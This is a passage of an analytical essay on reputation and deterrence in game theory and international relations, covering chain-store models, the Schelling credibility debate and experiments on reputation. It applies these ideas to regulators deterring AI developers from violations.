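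Trockel agreed that people modelling real markets no longer needed to worry about the paradox, because some doubt about an opponent is normal. But he pointed out that the 1982 papers had changed the game. In Selten's original game, where everyone is fully informed, the induction still holds. This objection matters little for a regulator, since no AI developer knows for certain what a regulator would be willing to do.

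### Why more entrants make a fight worth more

Suppose again that a is 2. If the first of the 100 entrants came in by mistake, a weak store could save 1 by sharing, but it would then lose the 93 markets that later entrants would have stayed out of, which are worth 186 in total. A fight always costs 1, but its value depends on how many entrants are still to come. Fighting the 93rd entrant protects only one more market, worth 2. With 1,000 markets instead of 100, the last six would still be open to entry, and the store would keep the other 994.

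The model supplies the steps missing from Schelling's argument. It also takes the argument to an extreme, since a single failure to fight permanently destroys the store's reputation.

The protection depends heavily on how large the penalty is relative to the gain from a violation. Suppose that fifteen AI developers decide one after another, and that each starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the regulator is tough. If each would gain $10 million from a violation and face a $40 million penalty if punished, b is 0.25, and the first twelve hold back. If each would gain $36 million, b is 0.9, and even the first developer goes ahead. It would hold back only if the developers believed that the chance of a tough regulator was above 0.9 to the power 15, or about 21%. With a hundred developers and the same b, a 1% chance would be enough to stop the first 57. If the gain is larger than the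 penalty, no reputation for toughness would deter them.

Deterrence also depends on the deterrer's own payoffs. In the earlier example of a regulator that loses 6 by punishing and 5 from each further violation, a is 5/6, slightly below the level the model requires. Kreps and Wilson found that entrants still stay out in this case when enough markets remain, though play near the end becomes more complicated. Impatience weakens deterrence more than a low value of a does. When a is 2, a weak store gives in to the first entrant if it values the next market less than a third as much as the current one. A regulator whose director expects to leave before the next case might do the same.

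Kreps and Wilson also report Paul Milgrom's observation that the threat can work even if every entrant knows the store is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Each entrant then expects the store to fight to protect its reputation with the others. So a developer with inside knowledge that a regulator dislikes going to court may still have reason to comply.

The 1982 papers offer less historical evidence than theory. Milgrom and Roberts mention early twentieth-century government inquiries into shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, but admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines were trying to deter anyone else. They also suggest that the price wars Procter & Gamble met when it brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States may have helped persuade it not to enter New York City, though the company would have been learning from its own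 experience rather than from another entrant's.

### What the model takes for granted

The entrants come one at a time. If all 100 came at once, the store would have no later entrants to deter, and a weak store would share every market. Each entrant would face a 1% chance of a fight, well below its threshold of 50%, and would enter. AI developers don't take turns, and several may cross a line within the same few months, before the regulator has dealt with any of them.

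Every entrant also sees every earlier outcome, and sees it correctly, whereas real onlookers may miss or misread a case.

The models assume that the store is either tough in all markets or weak in all of them. This assumption matters most because it lets entrants in one town learn from a fight in another. If the store's toughness varied independently from town to town, later entrants would learn nothing from a fight, and a weak store would have no reason to start one. Schelling's critics mostly attack this assumption.

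In the chain-store model, fighting one entrant does not reduce the store's ability to fight the next, and the hundredth price war costs the store 1, just like the first. By contrast, a regulator with one team of lawyers may be unable to take on a second company while the first case is in court.

Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a store might be the tough type because it has committed itself to fighting, for example through its managers' contracts. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, examined a store that may be able to bind itself in advance to a plan for every market. Entrants see the plan with a small chance of error. In the only equilibrium, every entrant comes in and the store never fights. Entrants work out which plan the store would rationally choose and dismiss any sign of a different one as an error, so committing to fight gains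 the store nothing. Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow randomized plans, which might restore the value of commitment. Still, the result suggests that it matters whether onlookers think a deterrer is tough by nature or has only announced a tough policy.

Each entrant in the model makes one decision and then leaves. Kreps and Wilson show that a single rival with 100 opportunities to enter would behave just like 100 separate rivals if the store knows the rival's payoffs. The model therefore also fits the Cold War. But if the rival might also be tough, it too has a reputation to build, and the two sides play a game of chicken in which each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first. *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* adds that several long-lived opponents can severely restrict a dominant player's ability to build a reputation. Large AI developers will face the same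 regulators for years, so these results may describe them better than the basic model.

### What a patient deterrer can secure

The 1982 results depend on which odd type of store the entrants think they might face. As Wolitzky notes, a small chance that the store always shares would change nothing. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a much more general result for one long-lived player facing an endless series of opponents who each play once. The Stackelberg strategy is the fixed course of action the long-lived player would most like to commit to, which for the store is to fight every entrant. If opponents give any positive probability to a type that always plays this strategy, the long-lived player earns at least a certain minimum in every equilibrium. As the player becomes more patient, that minimum approaches what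 it would earn if everyone knew it was committed to the strategy.

To prove this, suppose that the store fights every entrant. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half, so each fight at least doubles the probability that entrants assign to the store being the type that always fights. If that probability starts at 1%, six doublings take it to 64%, and a seventh would take it above 100%. So at most six entrants come in, whatever other types of store they consider possible.

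In the worst case, all six fights come at the start. If a is 2 and the store values each market at 99% of the one before, its average payoff per market, weighted the same way, is at least 1.82, compared with 2 if nobody ever entered. At 90%, the minimum falls to 0.59. An impatient deterrer gets much less from the guarantee because the fights come first and the benefits later.

Fudenberg and Levine had to qualify the result for games in which one side moves first, because different strategies can then lead to the same observed behavior. While nobody enters, for example, a store that would fight looks the same as one that would share. This does no harm in the chain-store game, since the store wants competitors to stay out. It could matter to a regulator that wants developers to try something new, such as reporting their own accidents in exchange for leniency. If no developer ever reports, they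 can't learn that the regulator's promise was sincere.

The guarantee also assumes that the game continues. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that play ends permanently. In these games, reputation can be worthless even to a patient player whose every action is visible, although the paper also identifies conditions under which the player still gets the full benefit. A regulatory agency would face this problem if a hard-fought case against a popular company led the legislature to abolish the agency.

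### Hegemons and allies

Political scientists soon applied these models to states. According to the theory of hegemonic stability, international order depends on one dominant state, the hegemon. In the benevolent version, the hegemon provides order on its own because it gains so much from it. In the coercive version, it makes smaller states contribute. Alt, Calvert and Humes (1988), in *Reputation and Hegemonic Stability*, modeled repeated dealings between actors of different sizes who are uncertain about one another. They argue that reputation unites the two versions, and that limits on a hegemon's power arise naturally in games where reputation matters.

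The chain-store game suggests one explanation for those limits. A hegemon may have to punish a minor ally at a loss because other allies are watching, and its hold over them weakens when they expect it to have few occasions left to punish anyone. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, cite an earlier version of the work as an application to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and its attempts to maximise long-run revenue. OPEC resembles the model in some ways, since it has one dominant producer, Saudi Arabia, and several smaller members tempted to pump more than their share. But the smaller members stay in the cartel for decades, while each entrant in the model plays only once.

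Robert Wilson, who co-wrote the 1982 paper, was cautious about such extensions. In *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, a paper for a workshop on preventing nuclear war, Wilson (1987) doubted that positive conclusions about markets would hold in politics. He wrote that game theorists could build a model to justify almost any prediction, and that few had checked the assumptions against how firms really decide. He also noted a laboratory experiment that had found no predatory pricing where theory made it likely. He thought the models were more useful for refuting generalisations.

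## Whether observers judge a threat by past conduct

Schelling's argument and the chain-store models both assume that onlookers use a deterrer's past conduct to predict what it will do next. Political scientists who looked for such predictions in the records of past crises found few. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's *Conflict among Nations* (1977), a study of how states bargain in crises, was an early source of doubt. Dafoe and colleagues list it among several works whose authors doubted that observers draw these inferences but did not doubt that leaders worry about them. Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press used the doubt about observers to argue against Schelling in the three books that commentators cited during the Syrian crisis of 2013.

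### Soviet lessons from distant wars

In *Peripheral Visions*, Hopf (1994) asked what Soviet leaders had learned from American conduct in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. He studied Soviet gains in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and Soviet losses in Ghana, the Middle East and Grenada.

Vietnam was a crucial test because the United States had fought there for years, largely to protect its reputation, and had lost. If Soviet leaders ever took one American retreat as a sign of others to come, as Dean Rusk had feared, they should have done so then. But Hopf found that they inferred nothing from American actions in peripheral regions about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. American officials had also assumed that confronting the Soviet Union in the Third World would reassure their allies in Western Europe, but Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet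 leader for most of the period, thought it had the opposite effect.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Rusk's view, and they make George Ball's more plausible. They are less damaging to a moderate version of Schelling's argument, because Angola and West Berlin differed in almost every way that mattered to Washington, and a sensible observer would have learned little about one from the other. Mitton complains in *Selling Schelling Short* that the critics refuted only an extreme version of the theory, and that complaint applies here. Hopf was not uniformly negative either. He called the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 a "boon for deterrence", though he thought the theory needed expanding to account for it.

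### How adversaries explain a retreat

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer offered a psychological reason why reputations might fail to form. People can explain someone's behaviour by character or by circumstances, and only an explanation based on character helps to predict what that person will do in different circumstances. Mercer argued that observers explain unwelcome behaviour by character and welcome behaviour by circumstances.

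| What the state does | How an adversary explains it | How an ally explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | By character, so a reputation for resolve can form | By circumstances, so no reputation forms |
| Backs down | By circumstances, so no reputation forms | By character, so a reputation for weak resolve can form |

An adversary that wins a concession is pleased and tells itself that the other side had no choice, so it has no reason to expect another concession next time. NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, gives the example of a state that protects an ally because the ally is economically valuable. The ally attributes the protection to its own value rather than to the protector's resolve, but if the protector ever fails to help, the ally, unlike the adversary, blames the protector's weakness. A protector may therefore gain a reputation among its allies for weak resolve but never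 for strong resolve.

Mercer tested this against deterrence theory in a series of crises before the First World War, and later studied the Korean War. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) reproduces part of a 2013 article in which Mercer reported that leaders did worry about their reputations but were often mistaken. His example was Dean Acheson, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility depended on the response to North Korea's attack.

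If Mercer is right, a regulator that drops a case against an AI developer loses little, because the developer will attribute this to weak evidence or good lawyers. A regulator that fines a developer may gain a reputation for toughness, but perhaps not with everyone. A competitor may welcome the fine, and by Mercer's logic it would then attribute the fine to the developer's circumstances and learn nothing about the regulator.

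The Falklands War does not fit Mercer's theory easily. Argentina welcomed Britain's earlier retreats over its colonies, so under the theory those retreats should not have given Britain a reputation for weak resolve there, yet Britain had one.

Dafoe and colleagues also doubt that Mercer's evidence counts against rational learning. Mercer contrasts people who revise their beliefs to fit the evidence with people who interpret the evidence to fit their beliefs, but a rational observer also interprets evidence in the light of what it already believes. Suppose that a tough regulator drops 20% of its cases and a timid one drops 80%, and that two developers, both reasoning correctly, see a regulator drop a case. A developer that was 95% sure the regulator was tough is still 83% sure, and may well attribute the decision to weak evidence in the case. A developer that was 50% sure is now only 20% sure,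 and will probably attribute the decision to the regulator's timidity.

### Power and interests

Press compared two explanations of credibility. In what he called past actions theory, leaders judge a threat by whether the opponent has kept its earlier commitments. In current calculus theory, they judge it by whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. Schelling's critics usually prefer the second explanation, and Press's test of it is the most detailed.

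*What causes credibility?* (Press, 2001) uses evidence from American and British archives on the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in these years and then backed down, yet its credibility grew, as Press expected from the balance of power and interests. If past conduct determined credibility, Western leaders should have taken each new threat less seriously. American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputations, but did not use the Soviet record to judge Soviet threats.

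Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, examined the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France made repeated concessions to Germany. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. The best-known counterevidence is Hitler's remark in 1939 that his enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had agreed the year before to let him take part of Czechoslovakia. According to The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*, Press answers that Hitler and his generals reasoned largely from the military balance. The remark does suggest that Hitler had drawn a conclusion about his enemies' character, but it can't show that he would have acted differently without that conclusion.

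Press concluded that countries waste the lives and money they spend on building a record of keeping commitments. He was more careful about scope in a statement that Marquez (2014) quotes in *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*, saying that power and interests, not past behaviour, drive a country's credibility "at least during crises".

The Berlin evidence is stronger than a lack of references to the past, because Soviet credibility rose when past actions theory predicts it would fall. But the broken threats may still have reduced credibility. If growing Soviet power raised it by more than the broken threats lowered it, Western leaders would still have taken each threat more seriously than the last. The case is strong evidence that power can outweigh a poor record, which matters for a regulator whose legal powers are expanding. It does not show how much more credible the Soviet Union would have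 been with a better record.

Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, object that Press, Mercer and Hopf relied on a few cases, either from before the Second World War or between nuclear rivals. Such cases, they argue, may be a poor guide to disputes between the United States and much weaker states. In their view, adversaries use American conduct in one crisis to estimate its interests and its willingness to use force in the next. They trace these inferences from Bosnia to Kosovo and then to Iraq and Syria.

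Harvey and Mitton's Syrian example can support either side. The United States had not responded to 11 earlier chemical attacks, yet when it threatened air strikes in 2013, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Harvey and Mitton credit lessons from earlier American wars. Press could reply that the threat worked despite the recent record, because the United States had overwhelming power and had moved ships into place. Harvey and Mitton's complaint about unsuitable cases applies even more to AI, since none of this history involves a regulator and a company.

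### Why leaders might worry for nothing

Many leaders think their opponents judge threats by past conduct, which is strange if nobody does. The American and British officials whom Press studied expected opponents to judge their threats this way, though they did not judge their opponents' threats this way themselves. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* suggests that leaders may assume foreign governments are more aggressive and irrational than their own. They would then fear that any retreat will tempt the enemy, while seeing the enemy's retreats as brief pauses in its aggression.

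Shiping Tang (2005) named this worry the "cult of reputation" and denied that reputations for resolve can form at all. States have no government above them to protect them from a mistake, so Tang reasoned that a state can't safely bet on an opponent's weakness and must prepare for a resolute one, whatever the opponent has done before. This may describe defence planning quite well. However, Argentina bet on British weakness in 1982, and Tang's argument does not explain why other governments would never do the same. The argument also applies poorly to companies, which can often survive a fine and may gamble on a regulator's leniency.

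Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo consider a simpler possibility, that leaders worry because reputations matter and the critics have looked in the wrong place.

### Where past conduct might be hidden

*Revisiting Reputation* makes the main theoretical argument that Press was wrong to treat past conduct and interests as rival explanations. In models of reputation, past conduct matters because it changes what observers believe about interests. Suppose AI developers know only that the most a regulator will spend to win a certain kind of case is somewhere between nothing and $10 million. If the regulator then drops a case that would have cost it $4 million, they can infer that its limit is below $4 million. A developer whose case would cost the regulator $5 million then has less to fear.

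A year later, that developer's managers may say only that the regulator doesn't care much about such cases. A historian reading the minutes would find a discussion of the regulator's interests and no mention of the dropped case. Press briefly acknowledged that using an adversary's history to assess its interests would count as evidence for reputation. But according to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in his case studies he mostly examined whether leaders cited past actions to justify their predictions, and paid much less attention to this indirect route. Dafoe and colleagues add that people seldom write down what everyone in the room already knows, so documents will tend to understate the importance of a well-known reputation.

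The argument could become unfalsifiable, since reputation may matter even when leaders don't mention the past. The reply to Press therefore needs a situation in which the two views predict different things, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo propose the period before a crisis. At that stage a challenger has little to go on except the deterrer's record and circumstances. Once the crisis begins, the challenger can also watch troop movements and listen to diplomats, and the earlier information becomes less important.

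Argentina's leaders discussed Britain's past retreats before they invaded the Falklands. Once the crisis had begun, they said repeatedly that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but they no longer explained why they thought so. A study confined to the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British task force would therefore find no direct evidence that reputation mattered. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, add that Argentina's leaders had been reluctant to commit themselves to the invasion, so there might have been no crisis to study if Britain had stood firm in earlier disputes. Argentina's leaders did judge Britain by its past conduct, but they judged wrongly, because they discovered too late that the British did not regard the Falklands as a colony like the others.

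### Counting challenges after a retreat

To see whether such cases were typical, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a database of 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, including threats to use force, displays of force, border violations and fighting. For each ordered pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether the first had started a dispute with the second. The order matters because a country that has just backed down may start a dispute to restore its image. A researcher who didn't know who started it could mistake it for a challenge by a rival that thought the country weak.

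The main measures count a country as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and as having shown resolve if it used force and achieved its full aims. They exclude other outcomes because observers might read those either way. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but its decision to fight a stronger enemy showed a good deal of resolve. Each measure starts at 1 in the year after the event and falls by 0.1 a year, so an event stops counting after a decade.

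The statistical models also controlled for other reasons for conflict, including the two countries' military and economic capabilities, how democratic they were, and whether they were allies, major powers or neighbours. Another important control was the number of disputes the possible target had been in during the previous ten years, because a country that is often in disputes has more chances both to yield and to be challenged.

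The results, with these other factors held constant, were as follows.

| Comparison | Chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than 2 times as high |
| The same, excluding challenges by the country it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, compared with not yielding over territory for ten years (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
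| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

Without the control for past disputes, the figure in the first row was more than two and a half times, so part of the raw difference came from quarrelsome countries. The main result held when the analysis was limited to possible targets with at least one recent dispute, when it used a separate database of international crises, and when a score that weighed retreats against victories and other disputes replaced the measure. It also held in a model that compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between pairs, such as an old hatred.

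The 60% figure is the most relevant to a deterrer with many challengers, because it comes from countries that had only watched the retreat. They seem to have learned from it, though less than the country that had won the concession. Yielding in a dispute about something other than territory had a much smaller effect on new territorial challenges than yielding over territory, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Replacing the leader who had backed down did not measurably reduce the damage, though experiments can examine this more directly.

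These findings contradict Mercer's claim that a retreat does not hurt a country's reputation with adversaries, although his theory predicts the benefit of a victory. The harm from a retreat was also much smaller than Rusk feared. Its effect was smaller than that of many traditional measures of power and geography, and slightly larger than the effect of the difference between a pair of countries with one full autocracy and a pair of full democracies.

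The percentages are relative, and a large relative increase in a small risk may not matter much. In the accounting-rule example, the deterrer had to prevent 1.2 further challenges to break even. Suppose the deterrer is a regulator watched by 14 developers, and letting a violation pass makes each developer 60% more likely to commit one in the following year. If each had a 5% chance to begin with, the rise is 3 percentage points, or 0.42 extra violations in total, and the regulator should let the case pass. If each had a 20% chance, the rise is 12 points, or 1.68 extra violations, and the regulator should punish. Nobody has shown that the 60% figure applies to companies, but a regulator also needs to know how likely developers already are to commit a violation.

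Earlier statistical work had given mixed results. Paul Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that states which made concessions in a crisis fared worse in later dealings with the same opponent. But they also often found that bullying made later crises harder to manage, which a simple theory of resolve would not predict. Vesna Danilovic found that a defender's interests in a dispute predicted whether deterrence succeeded better than its reputation did. Other researchers have found effects of past conduct on alliances, government debt and separatist conflicts.

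### Whether the data measure reputation

The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain disputed these conclusions in an exchange in War on the Rocks in October 2016. She had examined American attempts at compellence in crises between 1945 and 2007 and found that the United States had always followed through on its threats. Yet its threats after the Cold War failed more often than not, when they should have worked well if a record of action made threats effective.

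Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answered that Pfundstein Chamberlain had looked at the outcomes of crises, where reputation is hardest to see. They argued that countries with a good reputation face fewer crises in the first place. In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), she replied that their study did not measure reputation. They had defined it as what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but their data recorded only how disputes ended. To infer those beliefs from the outcomes, one must assume that all observers drew the same conclusion from a dispute and applied it the same way for years afterwards. She doubted this, since even the parties to a conflict often disagree about who won. In a short post, *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, she called their findings invalid.

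She was right that the data do not record anyone's beliefs. Her objection is especially persuasive for victories, because a country that wins wars may deter challengers by being strong. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had acknowledged that a victory could create a reputation for strength or for resolve. The objection is less persuasive for retreats without fighting, which reveal little about how well a country fights. But a country may yield because it is temporarily weak, perhaps after a mutiny or a financial crisis, and others may then challenge it because they can see the same weakness. Controls for capabilities would miss some of these temporary weaknesses. The fifteenfold figure for territory may also have another explanation, since a neighbour that has won one strip of land may return for the rest of the land it always wanted.

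"Invalid" therefore seems too strong. The average could rise without the observers agreeing, as long as more of them became bolder than became cautious. Pfundstein Chamberlain's cases show that a record of carrying out threats is not enough to make the next one succeed. But the United States always followed through in those cases, so they can't show whether failing to do so would have done it any harm.

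Both sides used Saddam Hussein as an example. Pfundstein Chamberlain pointed out that Saddam believed the United States would attack in 2003 and resisted anyway. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo attributed his resistance to what he inferred from past American conduct. He had seen the Americans leave Lebanon after a bombing killed marines in 1983, stop short of Baghdad in 1991, leave Somalia, and avoid casualties over Kosovo in 1999, and he concluded that they would not accept heavy losses in a battle for his capital.

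The two accounts are compatible if resolve has several parts. Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguishes the willingness to start military action, to bear its costs over time, and to inflict violence on the opponent. On her account, Saddam thought the United States was very willing to start military action but had little willingness to do the other two. An AI regulator might similarly have a reputation for opening cases but not for pursuing them through years of appeals, and opening another case would not correct that.

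The disagreement about policy was narrower than the one about method. Pfundstein Chamberlain accepted that nobody would take the United States seriously if it never followed through on anything. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo thought that losses on the scale of Korea would be far too great to accept for the sake of reputation now that the country had no rival like the Soviet Union. They still thought reputation especially valuable to a state with commitments in many places, because such a state cannot concentrate its forces everywhere at once.

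### Who gets tested

Both the case studies and the statistics depend on which disputes occur. Challengers consider a deterrer's reputation when choosing whom to challenge, so the disputes that occur can be misleading evidence about whether observers judge a threat by past conduct.

Suppose two regulators each oversee 20 developers, which would gain $1 million, $3 million, $5 million and so on up to $39 million from a violation. The penalty is $40 million. Developers think the strict regulator punishes 60% of violations and the lenient one 20%. Only the 8 developers with more than $24 million to gain begin a violation under the strict regulator, compared with the 16 with more than $8 million to gain under the lenient one.

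Each regulator then sends the offenders a warning so explicit that all of them now put the chance of punishment at 70%. Those with less than $28 million to gain stop. That is 2 of the strict regulator's 8 offenders, or 25%, and 10 of the lenient regulator's 16, or 63%. The strict regulator's warnings stop a smaller share because its reputation had already stopped the developers that were easiest to stop. Someone who studied only the warnings might conclude that a reputation for leniency makes them work better. Both regulators end up with 6 violations only because the warnings were so convincing.

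Challengers can also adjust how much they demand. A country with a weak reputation may face larger demands, and it may resist a large demand even though it would have accepted a smaller one. It would then appear no less resolute in crises than other countries.

A deterrer that everyone expects to back down may never face a visible test. It may avoid making threats it would have to abandon, while challengers take what they want without provoking a dispute. The database of militarised incidents would omit such a concession because nobody threatened or used force. Similarly, a regulator that expects to lose in court may never open a case, so researchers have no dropped case to count.

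Dafoe and colleagues argue that leaders who care about reputation will tend to back down when they expect little reputational damage and stand firm when they expect a lot. The retreats researchers observe will therefore do less damage than the avoided ones would have, which biases the measured effect of retreating towards zero.

None of this proves that reputation matters, because a bias against finding an effect is not evidence that the effect exists. Better evidence would compare an observer's estimate of a deterrer's interests before and after the deterrer backed down elsewhere, while its power stayed the same. A drop in the estimate would support Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, and no change would support Press. Intelligence assessments from quiet years may contain such estimates more often than the minutes of crisis meetings do. Experiments can come even closer to this comparison by giving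 people accounts of a deterrer that differ only in its past conduct.

### The debate in 2026

Researchers have moved back towards the view that reputation matters. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) reviews a group of newer books and finds an important step towards consensus on this point, as well as a clearer account of when reputation matters. It also finds that scholars still know little about the psychology of the people drawing the inferences and have concentrated on resolve at the expense of other reputations. A review in Small Wars Journal (2026) of a book on Taiwan and American reputation separates resolve from reliability, which it defines as an ally's view of whether Washington is willing and able to protect the ally's core interests. An ally with no doubts about American resolve might therefore still doubt the United States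 because it has too few ships.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 revived the policy argument about reputation. Many American commentators criticised the memorandum of understanding that followed, and Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* takes their criticism as a sign of damage to the U.S. reputation for resolve. The post assumes that such a reputation matters, and its question is how much it matters compared with the other parts of deterrence.

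Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, separated three steps that closely match the last three premises of Schelling's argument: revising one's view of the deterrer, expecting similar conduct elsewhere, and changing one's aims as a result. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, they ran an experiment in China that varied how participants saw the American response. Those who saw it as weak thought the United States less resolute, which contradicts the claim that observers ignore past conduct. But their attitudes towards Taiwan did not change. China's leaders may reason differently from the participants. Still, the result suggests that a deterrer can lose some of its reputation without facing a new challenge, if onlookers think the next case is different or have other reasons to hold back.

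## What carries over from one case to the next

The experiment in China about Ukraine and Taiwan suggests that a reputation formed in one dispute can make little difference to the next. How much carries over depends on what the two disputes share, such as the challenger, the issue, the leader, the institution that makes the threat, or the stakes.

*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2023) treats the overlap between two situations as a probability, α. With probability α, standing firm costs the deterrer the same in both. Otherwise the two costs are unrelated, and observers can learn nothing about the second situation from the first.

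Take again the developers who believe that a regulator notices half of all violations and punishes two in five of those it notices. They see it punish one firm. If a developer's α is 1/3, it thinks there is one chance in three that the regulator would treat its own case the same way, and in the other two-thirds it knows no more than before. It now expects punishment for a noticed violation with probability

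1/3 + (2/3 × 2/5) = 3/5

The overall chance of punishment rises from 20% to 30%, and a developer that stands to gain $10 million but risks a $40 million penalty drops its plans. With an α of 1/10, the overall chance reaches only 23%, below the 25% needed to deter the developer, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if α were above 1/6. The calculation assumes that the regulator punished for the sake of the case, not to impress anyone.

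Using a formal model, Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, found that a state's conduct in one dispute does not affect later challengers if its willingness to fight is very likely to change or differ between disputes. But a moderate chance of change makes states keener to build a reputation, because a state that may be less willing to fight later can prepare for that while it is still willing. A regulator that fears a budget cut next year would have a similar reason to bring cases now.

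### The same challenger and the same issue

Reputations seem to carry over best between similar cases. Goldfien and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Paul Huth, who found more evidence of reputations within pairs of countries and within regions than across the world. They also cite Mark Crescenzi's argument that a state learns more from how another state treats a third party if the observing state resembles that third party, and they note that Robert Jervis stressed the similarity of the situations.

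How much an onlooker learns from a case depends on how closely the onlooker thinks it resembles their own. A small AI developer might learn a lot from a fine on another small developer and almost nothing from a fine on Google, even if the regulator considers the two cases identical. A developer that wants to go ahead with similar conduct also has a motive to find differences between its own case and the ones that led to fines.

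### The same leader or the same state

In 1982 Robert Jervis asked whether a president who acts boldly gains a reputation only for himself or also for his successors. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) tested this in two experiments on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

In the first, 1,804 participants read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied four facts:

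- whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises
- whether A's current leader or a previous one had been in charge then
- whether the leader had complete or very little control over foreign policy
- whether A was stronger than B, weaker, or about equal

Participants then gave A, on average, an 80% chance of standing firm if it had done so before and a 35% chance if it had backed down. This gap of 45 percentage points was much the same whatever the balance of power, which counts against Daryl Press's view that observers look at power and interests instead of past behavior.

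The gap was smaller when A had changed leaders. Among leaders with complete control over foreign policy, it was 51 points if the same leader had handled the earlier crises and 28 if a predecessor had, so a little over half of the reputation stayed with the country. Keeping the same leader also made a 16-point difference when that leader had very little control, even though such a leader could hardly have been responsible for what happened.

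The second experiment used a more realistic confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a Brookings Institution war game. Iran had left nuclear talks, terrorists it backed had killed American tourists and scientists, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Participants put the chance that Iran would stand firm at 66% if it had done so before and 32% if it had not. The effect of past conduct was larger when Iran had the same leader as before, by 11 percentage points if the leader was powerful and 5 if not, but these differences were much smaller than in the first experiment.

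Renshon and colleagues conclude that a reputation attaches mainly to whoever has most influence over the decision. If one person decides, the reputation should largely leave with that person, but more of it should remain if a parliament, a party or a set of laws constrains the leader. They cite three earlier studies, including one on economic sanctions, that found stronger leader effects in more authoritarian countries. A reputation can also survive a change of leader because the successor comes from the same party or school and thinks the same way.

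American officials reasoned along these lines after Stalin's death. When Soviet leaders began to denounce him in 1956, US officials wondered whether the Soviets were trying to gain respectability by breaking with the past. By 1960 a US diplomatic record described Khrushchev as lacking Stalin's arbitrary control, which would make his character a less reliable guide to Soviet policy.

The experiments are better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are. Participants in the first experiment knew little about Country A except what the researchers had varied, so they had little else to base a judgement on. In another experiment, Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave participants a wider range of cues and found that ordinary citizens treated past actions as one important cue alongside capabilities, stakes and signals.

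Online volunteers may also respond differently from heads of government. Goldfien and colleagues cite a comparison of 48 pairs of experiments, each run on both elites and the public. The effects were statistically indistinguishable in 88% of the comparisons, which makes the samples less of a concern.

### Tough conduct at home

In August 1981 President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, even though many Americans sympathised with them and it meant fewer flights. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, called it "Reagan's first foreign policy decision", although the strike had nothing to do with foreign policy. An aide to Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, reported that Soviet officials O'Neill met in Moscow were impressed by the firings. The story is second-hand, and it doesn't show that Soviet policy changed.

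Goldfien and colleagues argue that foreign observers can learn from such decisions under two conditions. The costs must resemble those of an international crisis (α measures how closely), and the leader must care a good deal about the domestic issue. The second condition matters because a leader may stand firm in a minor foreign crisis just to look tough. A leader facing an uprising at home is probably too worried about losing power to think about appearances abroad, so the response is more revealing.

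Researchers tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,878 people recruited online. Participants read about Arcadia, a fictional country in a dispute with the United States over a sea route, and each judged five possible Arcadian leaders. The researchers randomly varied the leaders' past actions.

| What the leader had done | Increase in the chance that participants thought the leader likely to use force |
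|---|---|
| Sent the military in an earlier foreign crisis, instead of giving up territory | 26 points |
| Violently repressed protests, killing 2,000 civilians, instead of telling the police to stand down | 24 points |
| Killed the previous leader in a coup, instead of being appointed | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise on a health reform, instead of making concessions | 7 points |
| Went ahead with a speech at a university hit by scandal, instead of cancelling it | About 2 points |

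The first two effects were statistically indistinguishable. In a smaller follow-up about a future Chinese leader, with 486 participants, repressing protests had only about two-thirds the effect of standing firm in a foreign crisis, and the speech had no detectable effect.

The results for violence may reflect cruelty more than resolve. A leader who kills protesters has shown a willingness to inflict harm, which Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguished from a willingness to bear costs. In the follow-up, a leader who ordered police to burn down a village suspected of hiding terrorists seemed more likely to use force than one who fought terrorists lawfully. Goldfien and colleagues themselves suggest that a lack of ethics adds to the impression of resolve. The health reform is a better guide to what a regulator could achieve by being stubborn, and its effect was about a quarter as large as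 that of a past foreign crisis.

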